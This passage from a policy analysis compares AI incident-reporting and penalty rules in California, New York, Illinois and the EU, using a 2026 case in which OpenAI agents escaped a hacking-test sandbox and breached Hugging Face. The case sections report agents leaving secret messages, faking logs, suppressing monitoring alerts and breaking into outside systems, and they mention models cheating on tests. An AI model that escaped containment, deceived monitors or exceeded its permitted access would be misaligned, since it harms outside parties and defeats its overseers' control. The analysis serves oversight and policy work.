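SB 53 probably would not force a prompt report in the water-plant case. There is no critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. The company does not have to publish a report, because it has not released the model. It must still submit a quarterly summary, but that covers only assessments the company has made, and an engineer's chance observation may not be one. Even a formal assessment might leave the finding out, because a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directed the model step by step might fall outside that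 definition. The July version of the bill had included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

### What the Attorney General can punish

Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under the act, and only from large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still report incidents, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not mention them. It gives four grounds for a penalty:

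- failing to publish or submit a required document, or producing one that does not comply
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with the company's own framework

A company can therefore be punished for breaking its own framework, so SB 53 goes beyond disclosure and holds each company to a conduct standard that the company wrote. Suppose a framework promises that any model with a certain level of hacking ability will stay on isolated servers. If the company moves such a model elsewhere, it is in breach, even if it reports the move and nobody is harmed.

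The act has no outcome penalty, although it leaves other law in place, including the ordinary law on accidents.

Letting companies write their own standards rewards vagueness. A company can be fined for skipping a specific precaution it promised, but it faces little risk of a fine if it promised only to "consider appropriate measures". The Attorney General could argue that a very vague framework does not comply with the act, but the act requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject. A company can also change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the change and a reason. Publication has some value because it shows when a company has weakened its commitments, but it does not prevent the company from weakening them.

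SB 53 also does not specify which tests developers must run, so the duty to test is only as demanding as each developer's own framework.

### How large the fine is

The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue.

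It is more useful to compare the fine with what a company might gain by staying silent. At that rate of revenue, a company would lose about $1.8 million if reporting a danger delayed a product and cut its revenue by 1% for a single day. The largest possible fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than the lost revenue even if the company were certain to be caught. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is only $100,000. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but the act does not explain how to count violations. Unlike Proposition 65, it sets no daily rate, so it is unclear whether a report that arrives 30 days late is one violation or thirty.

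If SB 53 deters large companies from hiding things, it probably does so mainly through the threat of bad publicity, which depends on someone discovering what they hid. If a court found that a developer had lied about a catastrophic risk, the loss of customers and political goodwill could hurt the developer far more than the fine.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet made the opposite complaint. They argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, that 15 days could be too short to establish the facts, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The act partly addresses the timing concern by letting developers amend their reports later, and it ties the fine to the severity of the violation. A general right to correct violations would have been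 a mistake, because a company could have withheld a report until the Attorney General found out, then filed it within the 60 days and paid no fine.

The state also planned for only modest enforcement. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a California Legislature analysis for the Assembly floor vote, reports estimates that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle reports and summaries. If the Justice Department hired staff to bring cases, they might cost at least a few hundred thousand dollars. Stanford Law School adds that the Attorney General has to weigh these cases against consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights work, and that people harmed by a model cannot sue under the act.

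### Whistleblowers

With fines this low and few officials to look for violations, enforcement depends heavily on employees who know what a company has not reported. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who raised the concern monthly updates, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

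Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but they must show that their disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the disclosure. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

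The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the water-plant case, who noticed the hacking ability while writing code, might not qualify. A late amendment removed contractors, which excludes many of the outside specialists whom developers hire to attack their models and find weaknesses.

The industry groups thought the whole chapter unnecessary, since California already protects employees who report violations of the law. But the working group had pointed out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal, which leaves a gap in that protection. SB 53 largely closes this gap for large developers by making such a breach a violation of the act, so the general law should protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports one. The engineer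 is still unprotected if the danger is real but the company has not breached its policy, which is likely to be the case with dangers that nobody foresaw.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, and amendments then brought it close to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports that the final text adopts California's thresholds for developers and drops both mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's.

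Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Where California and New York differed, Illinois generally chose the stronger version, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It took the whistleblower provisions from California and the approach to repeat violations from New York.

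| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
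| Maximum penalty for later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

(CSIS lists 15 days for Illinois, but the act as passed has 72 hours.)

When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a slow investigation can delay the report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But Illinois copied California's four kinds of incident, so its shorter deadline still does not apply to most near misses.

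The bigger change is that, from 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the sections on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

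An audit like this mainly raises the chance that a violation is detected. If that chance rose from 10% to 50%, the expected fine for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. That is still small for these companies, but a published finding of non-compliance could hurt them more than the fine. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep anyone safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if no single fee depends on the findings.

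Illinois also has a rule that looks like a penalty default. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the statement contains only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its test results. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. The fees do make developers pay for running the act, whereas California's estimates assume that taxpayers will.

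The state will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should help settle who these laws cover. Stanford Law School wrote that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both counts rely on what outsiders can infer about training runs. Anthropic appears in neither count, but it told California's legislators that SB 53 would govern developers like itself.

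Illinois copied California's whistleblower duties but left out much of what makes them enforceable. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while the Illinois act expressly creates no right to sue. The Illinois act also leaves retaliation off its list of violations that carry a civil penalty. An employee in Illinois would apparently have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

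These laws passed partly because the largest developers found them acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it. According to CSIS, the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. The main political threat has come from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

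### Whether disclosure can constrain a developer

Stanford Law School's post on SB 53 scores the act at 1.75 out of 5 against a set of principles for responsible AI. The score depends heavily on the choice of principles, and the post's specific objections are more useful. SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests, or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. The post argues that a law like this would have created an appearance of oversight without preventing the Chernobyl disaster.

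The objection about failed tests is too strong, because the post leaves out the penalty for breaking a company's own framework. If the framework commits the company to holding back a model that fails a test, releasing the model anyway is a violation. But no company has to make that commitment, and a company that has made it can withdraw it, so the post is right that SB 53 guarantees no minimum level of safety.

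Anthropic gave the supporters' answer in its letter to the legislature, arguing that disclosure avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and that SB 53 would make practices that leading developers already followed into legal duties. Without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, since a rule that matches its own practice requires little change from it and binds its rivals. The argument is still reasonable, and more modest than the claim that Stanford Law School attacks. The law only has to stop companies from quietly cutting back, which a duty to publish changes and give reasons can plausibly do.

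Stopping developers from weakening their safety practices is not enough if those practices are already poor. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SB 53 should make such gaps easier to see, since large developers have to summarize their assessments for each new model, but somebody has to act on the summaries to close the gaps.

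The legislature seems to have understood this. The act's opening findings describe its aim as greater transparency and add that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". But SB 53 sets no date for deciding whether safety rules should follow. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents each year, and the Department of Technology must advise on which models and developers the act should cover. Neither has to advise on whether disclosure is working. Illinois comes closer to requiring such advice. From 2029, its emergency management agency must report each year on developments relevant to the state's act and recommend any changes it thinks necessary.

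## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face as a test of reporting duties

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. An unreleased model had done something dangerous that its developer did not expect, which is the kind of event a reporting law ought to cover. But California's emergency officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

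### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. According to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their ability accurately. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the answers to the test.

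The legal research institute LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that an internal model OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, also took part. The local news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 joined the attack.

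Most of the dates come from Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), and the last one comes from MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 18 to 19 July | OpenAI employees begin to see signs that agents have escaped from the test |
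| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds seven bullet points to its first statement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 38-page technical report |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. According to Reuters reporting that Forlini cites, OpenAI worked out that its models were involved only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. No reporting deadline could have stopped this attack, because it was over before OpenAI knew about it.

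An earlier warning would have needed a report on earlier events. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If the law had required a report within 15 days of that detection, the state would have received one by mid-June, about three weeks before the attack began. The state government might still not have known what to do with it.

### Whether the law required a report

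California, New York and Illinois share four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. The first, unauthorized access to a model's weights, does not apply, because public accounts describe agents searching for test answers and nobody has reported an injury.

The second is a catastrophic risk that materializes. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. That is far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

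The third category, loss of control, best describes what happened, since hundreds of agents left their test environment and spent days attacking another company. But loss of control also counts only if someone dies or is injured.

The remaining possibility is deception, which applies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

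Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, assessed the conditions soon after the breach. They could not tell from public reporting whether the agents had hidden anything or had simply used every available means to solve the task. They thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception for evaluations, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths.

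Evidence from August strengthens the case for a report. According to Mission Local, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. A falsified log is hard to see as anything other than deception aimed at monitoring. It is still doubtful whether the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk, though a court could reasonably find that it did. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and this incident involved both.

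State officials read the law more narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so he may not have known about the faked logs. But the office seemed just as sure in September, when Mission Local quoted a spokesperson as saying that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

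KQED also says that the law did not require a report. It describes reportable incidents as those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and says the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But under the act, deception can be reportable without any injury, and the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. Arnold and Llerena say it is unclear whether the law required a report, which fits the act's text better.

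### A duty that depends on the investigation

This lack of clarity is a serious fault in a reporting law. OpenAI could not know whether its agents had been deceptive, or what that implied about catastrophic risk, without investigating. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are meant to produce such information, so the duty to report should not depend on a company already having it.

If OpenAI discovered the incident on 18 or 19 July, its 15 days to report ended on 2 or 3 August, more than three weeks before the technical report came out. The earlier starting point in Illinois would not have helped much, because the developer would still need grounds to believe that deception had occurred and that it demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

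An unclear duty also weakens the fine. If there is only a one in four chance that a court would find the incident reportable, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million becomes an expected fine of $250,000, even when the incident is public knowledge.

OpenAI may also have had no duty to report because SB 53 requires reports only about incidents involving models above its threshold of 10^26 computing operations. According to LawAI, public data does not show whether the internal model exceeded that threshold. If it did not, the duty would depend on whether GPT-5.6 Sol did and on how much Sol contributed to the deception. A model that is better at hacking than its predecessors could fall outside the law if OpenAI found a way to train it with less computation.

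Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right about its wider duties, such as outside audits. But SB 1047 used the same computing threshold, so it would have raised the same doubt about the internal model.

### What OpenAI disclosed anyway

If SB 53 had clearly applied, OpenAI could have complied with a few sentences. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. OpenAI voluntarily published far more than that. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Journalists also can't obtain the report through a public records request, because the act exempts it, according to the text on the legal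 database CounselStack.

| | Compulsory report under SB 53 | OpenAI's voluntary disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Within 15 days of discovery | First statement on 21 July, full report on 26 August |
| Contents | Four basic items | A 38-page account, including plans to prevent a repeat |
| Readers | State officials, who may pass it to some other parts of government | Anyone |
| Outside investigation | None | METR and Redwood Research, within limits that OpenAI set |

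Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the investigators to events in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

Those were some of the most important questions. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed what policymakers still needed to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had secured the test environment properly, and whether similar incidents should have warned it. A voluntary investigation can describe the models' behaviour in great detail without examining the company's. The state laws do not solve this problem. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation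 must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

According to Xinhua, California's later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The total depends on what counts as losing control, but if the figures are right, even the company under the most pressure to be open had disclosed only about a third of these incidents.

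### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble outside the company before July. In May they flooded RubyGems, a code registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI Office about the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the office about the portal. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to another May incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

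Matias and Zhang (2026) say in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly identified similar cases that had not previously come to light. Some of these companies may have already known about their cases and kept quiet, but others may never have looked, and a reporting duty alone would not have revealed those cases.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it. SB 53 would not require a report of such a break-in if it involved no deception or injury,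 however many companies' systems the models entered.

Meta also disclosed that its AI had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an odder case that came out in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

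Nobody was hurt, but the episode shows a model taking a real action after its test environment failed, which is much the same weakness that mattered in the more serious cases. SB 53 would probably not require a report of it. The White House said in response that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for this. The practices federal agencies published that month were voluntary.

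### Attorneys general turn to other laws

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have violated existing consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI reporting laws, did not sign the letter.

The letter told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to preserve 11 categories of material, covering the July attack, any earlier intrusion by its models, and any internal complaints about the safety of its tests. It warned that a court could penalize the company for failing to keep this evidence. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gave OpenAI a reason to keep records that SB 53 did not clearly require.

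The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all evaluations that prompt its models to pursue advanced hacking until it showed it could run them safely. This request is harder to reconcile with forcing companies to look for dangers. Developers use such evaluations to learn what their models can do, and a company that expects to lose its testing programme if one test goes wrong has a reason to test less. But this test had harmed an outsider, and OpenAI could meet the condition by building a better sandbox. The states were asking for a conduct standard for testing, which an information duty does not provide.

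California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order to change the company's practices. Those profits could far exceed an SB 53 fine.

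OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A spokesperson pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published. The complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

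That could lead other developers to publish less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting remained almost entirely voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI had disclosed too little. Both points support a compulsory rule, because it would place secretive companies under the same duty as open ones.

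### Attempts to rewrite the definition

OpenAI had asked for a stronger law before California sued. On 21 August it proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

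That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach. It would probably not cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching another company, even though this could be a sign of a later attack. The visa applications might also fall outside it, because the model submitted a public form and did not break into anything.

Governor Newsom of California responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Only the legislature can amend SB 53, so the order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes, working with outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations were to address a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover the recent cases. They were also to address independent checks on developers' safety documents, outside auditors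 based inside developers' labs, and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

LawAI responded to the order by proposing detailed amendments to SB 53. Its first priority was to base reporting on events that a developer can observe instead of on difficult judgements. A company would have to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, unauthorized access to unreleased weights, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the July breach without first deciding whether its agents had been deceptive or what their actions implied about the risk of catastrophe.

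The proposal would also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without this requirement, a wider definition would reward companies that monitored their agents badly, since they would have less to report. This may be the most useful of the amendments, because OpenAI took days to notice an attack by 700 of its own agents. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as "reasonable" monitoring, which would in effect mean writing a conduct standard.

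Developers would also report near misses and anything else they believed was material to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that tying this last category to the developer's own belief avoids legal uncertainty, because a company knows what it believes. But this would also make the duty difficult to enforce, because to punish silence the state would need emails or witnesses showing that managers had thought the event was important.

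Other amendments cover what happens after a report. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish what it found. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. These powers would have let the state ask what OpenAI knew in May, a question the voluntary investigation left out. The office could also send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness, and add new categories of incident without waiting for the legislature.

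The reporting duty would apply to any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training, so it would cover the internal model whether or not it had passed 10^26 operations. The duty would still miss some AI incidents. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model might not know.

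LawAI would also replace the quarterly summaries of internal use with reports on each type of catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer had planned an assessment. Each report would have to include any finding that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the state. This capability notice could apply to the company in the water-plant case, even though it has had no incident. But the company's risk staff would first have to hear about the engineer's discovery and accept that it raised the risk substantially.

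If a broad definition counted each attempt to get around a control as an incident, a developer might have hundreds to report, and a small state office could easily overlook the important ones. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. They suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and rapid notice for the few that need an immediate response, which seems sensible.

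GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on the same day as the executive order, makes several of the same recommendations, including reports of near misses and rules on preserving data. It also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents, a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Tracing matters because a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know it caused, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own test.

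### What came of the order

The administration released its recommendations on 18 November. Besides widening incident reporting, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state order a developer to shut a model down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

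Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he wanted better evidence, and his administration was now recommending outside checks and a shutdown mechanism, both of which were in that bill. Supporters of the modest claim would predict roughly this order, with information first and safety rules afterwards. However, little of the information seems to have come through SB 53. GovAI says the public learned about the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. California got its evidence because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and companies then chose to talk about it.

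*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Newsom was planning a second order so that agencies could start preparing before any of the bills passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. Until the legislature changes the law, a developer whose agents break into another company can still argue that it has nothing to report.

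## The EU AI Act's fines for withheld information

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to that office. Euractiv also reports that California's officials thought their own law did not require a report.

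The Act also allows much larger fines than the American state laws. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for withholding information from it, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, so the EU does not rely on information duties alone.

### What providers of the most capable models owe

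Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model qualifies or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before the model is finished. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model.

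This is the closest thing in the Act to a capability notice, but from it the Commission learns little more than that a powerful model is coming. In the water-plant case, the company would have sent its notice long before the engineer noticed the hacking ability, and it would not have to send another after the discovery.

Article 55 adds four further duties for these models.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Kind of rule |
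| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify | Tell the Commission that a model qualifies, or will qualify | Information duty |
| Evaluate | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and document the tests | Information duty |
| Assess and mitigate | Work out what large-scale risks the model creates, and reduce them | Information duty for the assessment, conduct standard for the mitigation |
| Report | Track, document and report serious incidents, with possible corrective measures | Information duty |
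| Secure | Protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack | Conduct standard |

California's SB 53 lets each developer choose its tests in its own framework. The EU rule, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That is vague, but it lets a regulator object that a company's tests were poor. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the dangers that the Commission expects providers to address, which include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A company that never tested its model's hacking ability would therefore probably be in breach, even if it had seen no sign that the model could hack. A general hacking test could still miss a specific ability to attack water-plant software.

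The Commission can fine a provider only for intentionally or negligently breaking a rule or ignoring a demand. A company that does everything the Act requires owes no fine under these provisions, even if its model causes a disaster.

### What the Commission can demand

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

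*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. It can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The provider must give the evaluators access, which can include source code. Finally, if the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

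At the later stages, the office can open a structured dialogue before it makes a demand. If the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. WSGR notes that the office prefers to start even more gently, with "technical compliance dialogues".

The power to fine backs up all three. European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds:

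- breaking a relevant rule of the Act
- failing to comply with a request for information or documents, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

Withholding information is therefore punishable on its own. Suppose the Commission asks the water-plant company for everything its staff know about the model's hacking ability, and the reply leaves out the engineer's finding. The Commission could fine the company for the incomplete answer if it showed that the omission was intentional or negligent. It would not need to prove that the model was dangerous or that its safeguards were weak.

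This matters because, under a standing duty to report, the company could argue that a chance observation by one engineer was neither an incident nor a formal assessment. That argument fails once the Commission has asked a direct question. But someone at the Commission has to think of the question, and nobody outside the company knows about the water plants. The office can partly solve this by asking broad questions, such as a request for every dangerous ability that staff have noticed in the past six months, whether or not anyone was testing for it.

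Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

### How much a fine could be

The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for any larger company. (Christoph gives a lower cap, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets one maximum for all four grounds.)

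For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of annual turnover at more than €9 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. If the Commission based a fine on Anthropic's 2026 turnover, that quarter alone would add 3% of that, or $510 million, to the maximum. For a company growing quickly, the year the Commission uses may matter as much as the percentage.

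A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. That is a serious threat to a company that refuses to answer, because the Commission will certainly notice. But if a company hides a bad test result and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is at most 0.3% of turnover, or about 26 hours of revenue. A company that expected to lose more than that by disclosing the result, perhaps because of a delayed launch, would still gain by hiding it. The fine is much larger than California's, but audits and whistleblowers are still needed.

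The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, a complaints tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report its provider, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If these channels raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected fine would rise to five or six days of revenue.

Few companies are likely to face the maximum fine. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made under a code of practice.

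### When an incident is serious enough to report

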